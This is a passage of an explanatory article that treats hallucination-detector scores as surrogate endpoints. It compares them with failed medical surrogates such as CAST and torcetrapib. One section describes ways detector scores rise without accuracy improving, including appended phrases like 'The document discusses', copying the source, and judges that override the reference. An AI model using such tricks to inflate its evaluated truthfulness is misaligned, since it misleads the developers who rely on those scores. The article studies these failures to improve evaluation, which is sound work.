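# Hallucination detector scores as surrogate endpoints for truthfulness

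## What hallucination detectors measure and what a surrogate endpoint is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce fluent text that is false or unsupported by evidence. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), uses "hallucination" for both faults. A hallucination detector is an automated system that returns a verdict on whether the claims in a model's output are true or supported. The detector score is the average verdict over a set of outputs, with higher numbers meaning "judged more truthful". Developers rely on these scores because human fact-checking is slow and expensive.

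In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measure used in place of the outcome people care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Some drugs improved a surrogate but harmed patients, so statisticians worked out when a surrogate can be relied on. Their methods also apply to detector scores.

Suppose a developer retrains a model to make it more truthful. The old and new versions answer the same thousand questions, and the detector score rises from 70 to 75. The five-point rise is a change in the detector's verdicts. To conclude that the new answers contain fewer false statements, the developer has to assume something about how the detector behaves on both models' text, and that assumption may be wrong. This situation is common. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which presents a method for making long answers more factual, uses the detector VeriScore as its primary measure,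 with OpenAI's GPT-5 doing the checking.

### How detectors arrive at a score

One common design for long answers breaks the text into short claims, retrieves evidence for each and asks a language model whether the evidence supports the claim. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied it to biographies, with Wikipedia as the evidence. Their measure is factual precision:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

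Take an answer about Marie Curie with five claims, checked against an encyclopedia:

1. Curie was born in Warsaw. (Supported)
2. She was born in 1867. (Supported)
3. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. (Supported)
4. She won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. (Supported)
5. She died in 1936. (Not supported: the year was 1934)

Precision is 4/5, or 80%. FActScore is the average of this figure over all the prompts that the model does not refuse to answer. In the automated version, a search component fetches five passages from the subject's Wikipedia page, and a language model receives the passages and the claim, followed by "True or False?".

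SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) replaces Wikipedia with Google Search and adds steps that rewrite vague claims and discard irrelevant ones. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both systems extract everything, including sentences that nobody could verify, such as a comparison of a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and checks each against up to ten search results. It also rewards coverage by measuring recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. K is the median number of claims that models produce for that kind of question. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R).

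Measuring coverage can change which answer ranks higher. With K = 5, the Curie answer has precision 0.8 and recall 0.8, so its VeriScore is 0.8. A shorter answer with only the first three claims has precision 1.0 and recall 0.6, so its VeriScore is 0.75. FActScore ranks the shorter answer higher while VeriScore ranks the longer one higher, even though each claim gets the same label under both measures.

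Other detectors skip the search and compare a text with a document supplied in advance, which suits summaries and answers drawn from retrieved files. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents a small model that takes one sentence and one document and returns a score. The sentence counts as supported if the score is above a threshold, normally 0.5. With several documents, support from any one is enough. AlignScore, an earlier system, scores whole texts. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or pieces of words), scores each sentence of the output against every chunk, and averages the sentences' highest scores.

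A third approach needs no source. It asks the model the same question many times and measures how much the answers disagree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and group those that mean the same thing, which they test by checking that each answer implies the other. They then compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is a group's share of the answers. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. If seven of the ten answers were right and three wrong, the entropy would be about 0.61. If all ten named the same variant, the entropy would be zero, whether that variant was right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method catches arbitrary errors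 but misses those a model makes consistently, such as a misconception learned in training.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applies the same principle to individual sentences. It draws 20 further responses to the same prompt and, in one variant, asks a language model whether each of them supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average, so a sentence that 5 of the 20 responses fail to support gets 0.25. A developer who wants higher scores to mean more truthful must reverse the scale.

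Some detectors use the model's internal activations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations at each token and returns the probability that the token belongs to a fabricated name, date or citation. Claude 4 Sonnet produced the training labels by looking the entities up on the web, so the probe learns to reproduce another detector's verdicts. They measure the probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen fabricated item higher than a randomly chosen genuine one; guessing gives 0.5. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the probe reached 0.87, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy.

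Internal signals can respond to things other than falsehood. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) tested three summary statistics of a model's activations, computed without a trained probe, on template answers with one defect at a time. Across a mix of arithmetic, history and counting questions, two of the statistics detected irrelevant answers with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.96, but badly wrong numbers with AUCs of only 0.57 and 0.60. The templates are artificial, and the AUCs for wrong numbers were much higher within arithmetic alone. Still, retraining could improve a model's score on such a statistic merely by making its answers relevant more often.

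The simplest detector is a language model that takes a question and an answer and classifies the answer as hallucinated or not. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, tested this approach on 800 question-and-answer pairs from real conversations. Three human annotators had marked 31.4% of the pairs as hallucinated, with only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.591, where 1 is perfect). The researchers judged the models they tested inadequate for real use, though newer models may do better.

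### Support, truth and benefit

Most of these systems check whether a source supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues explicitly define precision relative to a knowledge source that users consider reliable, and leave aside whether a claim is "globally" true.

A claim can be true without being supported by a given source, or supported by it and still false. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support, and searched the rest of the web. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir that Wikipedia did not mention. They also found a Wikipedia article that credited a film producer with several awards for one film, while a table in the same article correctly listed one award, so a model could repeat the false claim and have a source for it.

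The human study behind VeriScore shows how much "unsupported" differs from "false". Annotators compared 320 claims with search results and found 176 supported and 9 contradicted. The evidence for the other 135 was inconclusive. Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into an "unsupported" class, so the search results contradicted only about 6% of the claims in that class. Some of the rest were surely false, and some were too vague to check. A model could therefore raise its score by shifting towards facts that are easy to find online, with no change in how often it is wrong.

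The gap between score and truth is wider when a detector checks an answer against a supplied document. A summary that faithfully repeats an article's mistakes can score perfectly. Alansari and Luqman describe the opposite case, in which an answer adds a date for the manuscript of *Pride and Prejudice* that may be correct but doesn't appear in the source. Detectors based on repeated answers measure the model's consistency, not support or truth directly. Consistency is related to truth to the extent that the model's errors vary from one answer to the next.

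A text with high precision may still not benefit the user. Min and colleagues give the example of a short, high-precision biography of Mary I of England that recounts how she lost her place in the succession but omits how she regained it and became queen. A student who trusted every sentence could still miss the main point of the story.

So before measuring anything, the developer has to choose the true endpoint, the outcome that the study is about. Here it is the factual accuracy of the outputs, which needs a more precise definition, and medicine has a standard for writing one. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and the US National Institutes of Health, defines an endpoint as a precisely defined variable whose definition should specify the assessments, their timing, the tools and how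 results are combined. For a language model, the developer must decide which questions to ask, what counts as a claim, how to treat a refusal, and whether a wrong drug dose weighs more than a wrong birthday. The Curie answers show why these decisions should come before the results. A developer who waits can pick precision if the new model writes less and the combined score if it writes more, and report an improvement either way.

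Nobody observes factual accuracy directly, so the best available measure is a set of reference labels, which are judgments of truth by human fact-checkers or experts who apply the chosen definition.

### From a drug trial to a model comparison

The BEST glossary defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for an outcome that patients would notice, such as their symptoms, abilities or length of life. Researchers have evidence that the surrogate predicts the benefit to patients, but it does not measure that benefit directly. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as the primary outcome, depending on the disease area and the definition. Researchers usually do this to make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. The paper's examples include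 tumour response in place of overall survival.

| Drug trial | Model comparison |
|---|---|
| Drug (the intervention) | New training, a new prompt or added retrieval |
| Patients | Prompts |
| Control arm | The unchanged model |
| Surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure | Detector score |
| True endpoint, such as stroke | Factual accuracy, measured with reference labels |
| Treatment effect | Average difference between the changed and unchanged model |

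The analogy with drug trials is imperfect. In most trials, a patient receives either the drug or the control, while a developer can send the same prompt to both models and compare the answers. This makes model comparisons cheaper and more precise than drug trials, but it doesn't make the surrogate more trustworthy.

An intervention is any change to the system whose worth is in question. Its treatment effect is the average difference it makes to a measure, and every intervention has one effect on the surrogate and another on the true endpoint:

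- effect on the score = average score of the new model − average score of the old model
- effect on accuracy = average accuracy of the new model − average accuracy of the old model

In the opening example the first quantity is 5 points. The second is unknown.

Sensitivity, as used here, is the share of true claims that a detector accepts, and specificity is the share of false claims that it rejects. Many papers on detection swap the two terms because they treat the hallucination as the thing to find. Obeso and colleagues tested the web-searching system that labelled their training data by inserting 904 factual errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The system caught 729 of them, a specificity of 80.6%. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities, so its sensitivity was 84.2%.

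### Flagging an output and judging a change

People use detectors to flag individual outputs, so that the system can withhold a doubtful answer or a person can check it. They also use them to judge whether a change to the model worked. The BEST glossary has separate terms for the medical counterparts of these uses. A diagnostic biomarker detects a disease in a patient, while a surrogate endpoint substitutes for the outcome in a trial of a treatment.

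Most published evidence on detectors concerns flagging, which is usually measured by AUC. The AUC depends only on the order in which a detector ranks outputs. Suppose a detector adds 5 points to every answer from the retrained model, true or false, because it scores the new model's style higher. The average score rises by 5 points with no change in accuracy, but the AUC for that model stays the same because the ranking of its answers hasn't changed. A developer who tested the detector on the original and retrained models separately would find it equally good at flagging both times and would not notice the inflated scores.

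Drug regulators make the same distinction. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* lists the three kinds of evidence that an international body for harmonising drug rules looks for: a plausible biological link, studies showing that the surrogate predicts the outcome, and trials showing that treatment effects on the surrogate correspond to effects on the outcome. A good AUC is evidence of the second kind. The third kind requires comparing models, with reference labels for each model's outputs.

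Min and colleagues have data of roughly this form. Human annotators and automated checkers both scored biographies from three systems. One checker used ChatGPT with retrieved passages, and another combined a smaller LLaMA model with a second test based on word probabilities. The ChatGPT checker was better at spotting unsupported claims for all three systems. On biographies written by ChatGPT, its F1 score was 80.2, against 70.5 for the LLaMA checker. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsupported claims caught. Yet the ChatGPT checker overestimated the average precision of those biographies by 6.8 points, while the LLaMA checker was off by only 0.4. Most of the ChatGPT checker's mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, while the LLaMA checker made mistakes in both directions that largely cancelled out.

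The gaps between systems were less reliable than either average suggests. Human judges scored PerplexityAI, a system with web search, at 71.5 and ChatGPT at 58.3, a gap of 13.2 points. The gap was 7.2 points with the ChatGPT checker and 2.9 with the LLaMA checker. Both checkers ranked the three systems correctly, which is reassuring when the true differences are this large. But the LLaMA checker, nearly perfect on ChatGPT's biographies, scored PerplexityAI's 9.9 points too low. That shift between the two systems is about twice the retrained model's gain.

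## Drugs that improved a biomarker and harmed patients

In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors, expecting these patients to live longer. They treated suppression as a surrogate for survival, much as a developer treats a detector score as a surrogate for truthfulness. The trial that tested this expectation became one of medicine's best-known warnings about surrogate endpoints.

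### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart damaged by a heart attack often produces ventricular premature beats, which are extra beats that start in its lower chambers. Many patients don't notice them, but survivors who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly, usually because the heart falls into a rhythm that no longer pumps blood. Doctors reasoned that the extra beats could set off the fatal rhythm, and they had drugs that suppressed the beats. A portable heart monitor quickly showed whether a drug was suppressing them, whereas detecting an effect on deaths would take a large trial.

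The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began with a pilot study in 1982. According to the trial's registry entry, copied in Veeva's *cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial cast*, 500 patients received one of four drugs or a placebo. One aim was to find out whether any drug could suppress the beats safely for a year. The pilot was too small to show whether the drugs affected mortality.

The full trial, known as CAST, set out to answer that question. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Before the main comparison, doctors tried the study drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) on them and checked the effect with a monitor. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only these 1,727 entered the main comparison, in which they were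 randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. Everyone who got a drug in that comparison had therefore already shown the desired change in the surrogate, so the drugs should have reduced deaths in this group if suppressing the beats saved lives.

The investigators seem to have expected benefit more than harm. The rules for stopping the trial early included a formal statistical boundary for benefit but only an advisory one for harm, according to the statistician David DeMets in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*.

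The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms after an average follow-up of ten months. By then 56 of the 730 patients on these drugs had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The final count covered slightly more patients and divided the deaths by cause:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
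|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were more than two and a half times as common among the treated patients. Deaths from other heart problems also rose, mostly because more of the treated patients died of shock after another heart attack. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

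Nonfatal problems, including fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks, were about equally common in the treatment and placebo groups, so they did not reveal the harm. A doctor who looked at the monitor and asked about symptoms would have thought the treatment was working. When a patient died, the original heart disease was an obvious explanation. Researchers could detect the harm only by comparing the number of deaths in the two groups.

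Moricizine had not contributed to the excess deaths, so the investigators continued with only that drug in a second trial, CAST-II. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), they changed the entry rules to find patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias and enrolled people 4 to 90 days after a heart attack. Within two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing. Over the longer term, arrhythmias caused 49 deaths or cardiac arrests with moricizine and 42 with placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The investigators concluded that this use of the drug was "not only ineffective but also harmful", as quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010).

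These results changed medical practice. Flecainide's label now carries a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on US drug labels, about patients with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that doctors also prescribed fewer drugs of the same type, class IC, and turned to class III drugs, which have serious side effects of their own.

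Some cardiologists think the reaction to CAST went too far. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* objects that guidelines extended the ban to every class IC drug and to many heart conditions that CAST had not studied. The trial's first report had said it was unknown whether the results applied to other patients. The objection is fair because a trial is evidence about the drugs and patients it studied, and the same limit applies when a surrogate succeeds.

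### Better cholesterol, denser bones and more red blood cells

Heart attacks tend to be less common in people with high HDL cholesterol and more common in people with high LDL cholesterol. Torcetrapib improved both surrogates, raising HDL and lowering LDL, by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between them. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the ILLUMINATE trial of 15,067 patients. All of them took atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug (a statin), and half also took torcetrapib.

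After a year, HDL had risen by 72.1% in the torcetrapib group and LDL had fallen by 24.9%. Yet these patients had more heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events than the patients on atorvastatin alone (hazard ratio 1.25), and their risk of death was 1.58 times as high. Deaths were rare, at 1.2% in the torcetrapib group and 0.8% in the atorvastatin group, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010). The investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years, but stopped after a median of 550 days.

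The drug also raised blood pressure and the level of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. *The Off-Target Effects of Torcetrapib* reports an average rise in systolic blood pressure of 4.5 mm Hg and describes the hormonal change as separate from the drug's intended action. The evidence that higher blood pressure caused the harm is mixed. In a later analysis, patients whose pressure rose by 2.5 mm Hg or less died more often than those with a larger rise (1.5% against 0.9%). Patients were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the comparison cannot establish whether blood pressure was the cause. Barter and colleagues could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

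Fluoride increased bone density, the surrogate, but density did not reflect how strong the bones were. Women often lose bone after menopause, which makes fractures more likely, so a drug that increases bone density should prevent fractures. In a four-year trial, 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and previous spinal fractures received either sodium fluoride or a placebo, and all took calcium. Compared with placebo, fluoride increased median bone density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone, but reduced it by 4% in the shaft of a forearm bone.

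The women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures and the placebo group had 136, a difference that was not statistically significant. The women on fluoride also had three times as many fractures elsewhere, 72 against 24. The researchers thought that the newly formed bone might be weaker than normal bone. *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis* (Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues, 2000) reviewed the trials and also found denser spines but no reduction in spinal fractures. The risk of other fractures went up at higher doses.

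Of these cases, a trial of the drug Epogen in people with kidney failure is the closest to the problem with detectors. These patients often have too few red blood cells, and Epogen makes the body produce more. The statistician Thomas Fleming described the trial in a talk in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). It compared a standard dose with a higher one intended to raise haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, to normal. In analyses of the two arms, each 10-point increase in haematocrit was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. The higher dose raised haematocrit by almost 10 points, so it should have cut deaths by at least a quarter. Instead, the death rate was 30% higher than with the standard dose, probably in part because the drug promoted blood clots.

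So a surrogate can correlate with better outcomes among the patients in a trial and still rank two treatments in the wrong order. A detector that is good at flagging false answers can likewise give the better score to the less truthful of two models.

### Four ways a surrogate can fail

In *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, Fleming and DeMets (1996) give four explanations for failures like these, each concerning the causal paths that connect the disease, treatment, surrogate and outcome.

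| Why the surrogate fails | Example |
|---|---|
| The surrogate is not on the path from the disease to the outcome. | Pregnant women with HIV who have more CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are less likely to infect their babies. Raising the count with interleukin-2 does not reduce transmission. |
| The disease causes harm along several paths, and the treatment improves only the one that the surrogate measures. | Fluoride increased bone density without preventing spinal fractures. |
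| The treatment works along a path that the surrogate misses, or the surrogate is insensitive to its effect. | Gamma-interferon reduced serious infections in children with an immune disorder, with no change in the measure of bacterial killing. |
| The treatment affects the outcome through something unrelated to the disease process. | Encainide, flecainide, torcetrapib and high-dose Epogen increased deaths. |

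The gamma-interferon case differs from the others because the surrogate made an effective drug look useless. Researchers had planned to judge the drug by how well the children's cells killed bacteria, partly to avoid giving half of the children placebo injections three times a week. They worried that this measure might mislead them, so they ran a trial that counted serious infections instead. Early results showed 70% fewer infections with the drug. If the researchers had kept to their original plan, they might have abandoned it.

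CAST and torcetrapib are harder to classify. The death rate in CAST more than doubled. Suppressing a harmless sign would have left it unchanged, so the drugs must have done damage of their own, which is why Fleming gives CAST as an example of the fourth type. The first explanation may apply as well, because the extra heartbeats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart. Torcetrapib also belongs to the fourth type if its effects on aldosterone or blood pressure caused the deaths, but nobody has proved that they did.

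Fluoride fits the second explanation best, because a bone's strength depends on its structure as well as its density. This explains the missing benefit but not the extra fractures outside the spine, which suggest that fluoride also weakened some bone.

### Surrogates that earned trust

Blood pressure is one of the few surrogates that Fleming counts as validated. Across many large trials, the size of a drug's effect on blood pressure accurately predicted the size of its effect on outcomes such as strokes. The evidence covers drug classes that work in different ways, including diuretics, beta blockers, ACE inhibitors and calcium-channel blockers.

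Even so, Fleming limits this trust to the kinds of treatment and the outcomes in those trials. An audience member asked whether the same caution applied when a surrogate validated for drugs is used to support a health claim for a food. Fleming, using blood pressure as his example, replied that ideally he would validate each biomarker separately for each class of agent. He would be more willing to extend the evidence from drugs to a food that seemed to work by the same mechanism. He also warned that very large reductions in blood pressure are not always better.

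There is a strong biological argument for using HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, as a surrogate endpoint. The virus causes the disease, and antiretroviral drugs work by stopping it from multiplying. In trials of these drugs in the 1990s, patients whose viral load fell further were less likely to develop AIDS or die. Fleming thought that a year of undetectable virus was probably a fairly reliable sign of fewer AIDS-related illnesses and deaths in patients with CD4 counts below 150, whose immune systems were already badly damaged. He was much less sure that it predicted better long-term outcomes for recently infected people.

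The CD4 count was less reliable for comparing HIV drugs. DeMets describes a trial of two early drugs, ddI and ddC, in 467 patients who could not tolerate the standard treatment. After two months, the drugs' effects on the count differed by 20 cells, more than chance would readily explain. But almost the same number of patients developed AIDS or died in each group, 157 on ddI and 152 on ddC.

Recurrence of colon cancer is a third validated surrogate. In 18 trials of chemotherapy after surgery, treatments that delayed or prevented recurrence extended survival in proportion. Fleming wrote that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". He noted that death follows recurrence so soon in this disease that measuring recurrence saves little time.

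Lower LDL cholesterol has predicted longer survival with some treatments but not others. Early treatments, including special diets and older drugs, lowered it by about 10% across 50 trials, but overall survival did not improve. Statins lowered it by about 30%, and these reductions began to predict longer survival. Then torcetrapib lowered LDL by a similar amount, and more people died. The evidence from statins was sound, but it did not apply to a drug with a different mechanism. DeMets warns that even within the same class, success with one drug does not guarantee success with the next.

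For language models, the counterpart of a drug class is an intervention class. This is a set of comparable changes for which a developer assumes in advance that detector scores relate to truthfulness in the same way. Giving a model access to a search engine is very different from retraining it to write in a more confident style. If a detector's scores correctly predicted the accuracy gains from search, that would be weak evidence that they would predict the retrained model's accuracy.

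### Approval first, confirmation later

Patients with a fatal disease may not have time to wait for a surrogate to be validated. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions and address an unmet need. A company can get approval by showing an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", a lower standard than validation. The company must then run a confirmatory trial that measures the benefit itself. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

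A developer could similarly release a model based on its detector score, then have human fact-checkers test a sample of its answers. The developer would commit in advance to restoring the old version if accuracy had not improved.

Patients may take a drug approved on a surrogate endpoint before trials show that it is ineffective or harmful. The FDA gave bevacizumab accelerated approval for breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials did not show that patients lived longer, and the FDA revoked the approval in 2011.

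The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021 because it removed amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain, although none of the 11 members of the agency's advisory committee had recommended approval. Biogen, the manufacturer, abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial early, so the trial never showed whether patients benefited.

Relying on a surrogate also makes it harder to respond when a safety problem appears. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, received accelerated approval because it reduced relapses within a year. Doctors later linked it to a rare and serious brain infection. Fleming argued that doctors could have continued to use it with much more confidence if trials had already shown that it delayed the need for a cane or wheelchair.

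The FDA reached a final decision sooner when a company had started its confirmatory trial before the accelerated approval, although the balance between full approvals and withdrawals was about the same. Since the end of 2022, the agency has been able to require companies to have that trial under way before it grants accelerated approval.

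## How a detector score can rise when accuracy does not

A new prompt or more training can change how a model words its answers, how closely it follows its source, and how much it writes. Each of these changes can raise a detector score by itself, even if nobody trained the model on the detector. Most have a counterpart among the failed clinical surrogates.

### Wording that detectors reward

In ordinary text, some surface features correlate with accuracy. For instance, a summary that shares many words and names with its source is less likely to contain fabrications. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested how much six detectors depend on such features. Five were dedicated systems, including MiniCheck and AlignScore, and the sixth was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, prompted to rate a summary's consistency with its source. All six compare a text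 with a supplied document, so they measure whether the document supports the text.

The researchers first trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features alone, such as word overlap, shared names and how much the summary condensed the source. They called an example easy if the classifier got it right with reasonable confidence, hard if it got it wrong with reasonable confidence, and medium otherwise. All six detectors had their highest AUC on the easy examples and did poorly on the hard ones. AUC fell most for two older systems, QuestEval and SummaC-Conv. Human labelling errors may explain some of the decline, since the hard examples probably include some.

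An experiment by Ramprasad and Wallace comes closer to a comparison of two models. They took summaries that people had marked as inconsistent with the source, each with a minimally corrected version. They also had a GPT-4 model make harmless edits, such as paraphrasing, reordering sentences and swapping in synonyms. A good detector's score should rise after a correction and stay the same after a harmless edit. QuestEval's scores barely changed after corrections. With four of the other detectors, adding an irrelevant sentence from the source often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did, even though the error was still there. GPT-4o-mini did best, with scores that rose after corrections and mostly stayed the same after harmless edits.

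Finally, they looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and used them to build two empty phrases: the fragment "the document discusses" and a statement that the summary agreed with the document. When scored alone, the phrases got more than 0.2 points more than the real summaries on four detectors. Adding them to the end of a real summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as a factual correction did. These gains were often larger than the difference between summaries from small models such as Llama-7B and large ones such as GPT-4. The scores that GPT-4o-mini gave hardly changed.

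In one example, which the researchers chose because it was striking, MiniCheck gave a score of 0.005 to an unsupported claim that water has "structural memory". Adding "The document discusses" after the claim raised its score to 0.49. MiniCheck would still have rejected the claim at the usual threshold of 0.5, but a much smaller increase could put a borderline claim above that threshold.

One could object that nobody built these detectors to score meaningless phrases, but Ramprasad and Wallace answer that developers present them as suitable for any document and summary. A milder form of this score inflation could also happen by accident if a new prompt leads a model to start its summaries with "The document discusses how". Similarly, a drug can raise the CD4 count in pregnant women with HIV without reducing transmission.

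In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) repeated the test of harmless edits on summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers. A larger version of MiniCheck was the most stable of six detectors. AlignScore dropped sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased or shortened the summaries of human rights judgments, but was more stable on the other two kinds. A model that switched to plainer English could therefore score lower in one field but not in another.

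Both studies found that MiniCheck gives lower scores to sentences reworded with a negative, but the evidence from long documents is doubtful. An automated check flagged more than half of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with about 5% or less for every other edit. Mujahid and colleagues expected this and think many of the flags are false alarms. But in their own sample, the original says that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics and the rewrite says that they do not, so a detector should give the rewrite a lower score.

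The same study shows why a developer must keep the detector's settings fixed. AlignScore's average for the same legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when it received two neighbouring sentences on each side of every retrieved source sentence, instead of none.

Detectors that use a model's internal activations also respond to features of the text other than its accuracy. Yeats and colleagues inserted words such as "probably" and "maybe" into correct answers. The two statistics that had barely detected badly wrong numbers were somewhat better at detecting these hedges, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.66. So training a model to stop hedging could improve its score without making it more accurate. An answer that repeated itself with a different number each time scored better than a correct answer more than nine times out of ten.

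### When the judge has learned something different

Empty phrases have little effect on the scores language-model judges give, but these judges may rely on what they learned in training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with claims from Wikipedia, altered versions of those claims, and articles rewritten to support the alterations. Given a rewritten article, GPT-4o-mini should score the altered claim higher. In about 3% of cases, it instead scored the original claim higher, which was true but not supported by the article. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported claim higher only 0.2% of the time.

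Other judges do much worse when the conflict is starker. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models whether a candidate answer to a question was correct according to a reference answer. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, such as an unrelated person's name. The judges often rejected candidates that matched the new reference, although they should have accepted them.

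On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. The open model Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on the science questions, while a version that reasons before answering lost 13.8. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

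Lee and colleagues conclude that this is a fundamental limitation of language-model judges, but their GPT-5 results suggest that it depends heavily on the model. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that GPT-5.2 may be more prone to this bias than weaker models. That warning is an inference from how the model handled conflicting information in other tasks, so the direct test of GPT-5 is better evidence. A developer can test its own judge the same way, by swapping the reference answers.

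The bias matters when an intervention changes how often a model departs from common knowledge. Suppose a developer gives a model access to current company files, and it correctly names a new chief executive. A judge that learned the previous executive's name may mark the answer wrong. Accuracy would then improve without raising the score, much as gamma-interferon prevented infections without changing the laboratory measure. A change that made the model ignore the files and repeat the old name could raise the score while lowering accuracy. The judge's own knowledge helps only when it is right, the source is wrong, and the true endpoint is whether answers are true rather than whether the source supports them.

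### Copying the source

A model is less likely to misstate a sentence when it copies it than when it rewords it. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an article about a panda cub that made its debut in a five-minute live stream. Two summaries that stayed closer to the article got this right, but the most heavily reworded one described a live-streamed birth that lasted five minutes.

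To measure the effect, the researchers left each model unchanged and varied only how it selected words, penalising or rewarding long copied phrases. People then checked one sentence from each of 10,200 summaries against the source. For a model trained on one collection of news stories, 94.8% of the checked sentences were consistent with the source when it copied the most and 76.7% when it copied the least. For a model trained on another collection, the figures ranged from 82.2% to 53.5%.

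Support did improve here, so a higher detector score would be correct. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model had become better at restating a text in its own words. Similarly, fluoride made bones denser without preventing spinal fractures.

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) compared systems at the same level of copying so that they could separate the two kinds of improvement. They showed that the average scores of three detectors rose with the share of a summary's words that came from the source. Then they trained four control models to write news headlines, each on examples with a different amount of copying. The model that copied least took 50% of its words from the source, and human judges rated 72% of its headlines faithful. The model that copied most took 87% of its words from the source, and the judges rated 89% of its headlines faithful.

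The controls show how faithful we would expect a system to be if only copying had changed. The "expected" column below interpolates linearly between the controls.

| System | Words from source | Rated faithful | Expected from copying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation, which drops training examples the model fits badly | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
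| DAE, which trains only on words that a detector accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector, which picks the least copied headline that it judges faithful | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

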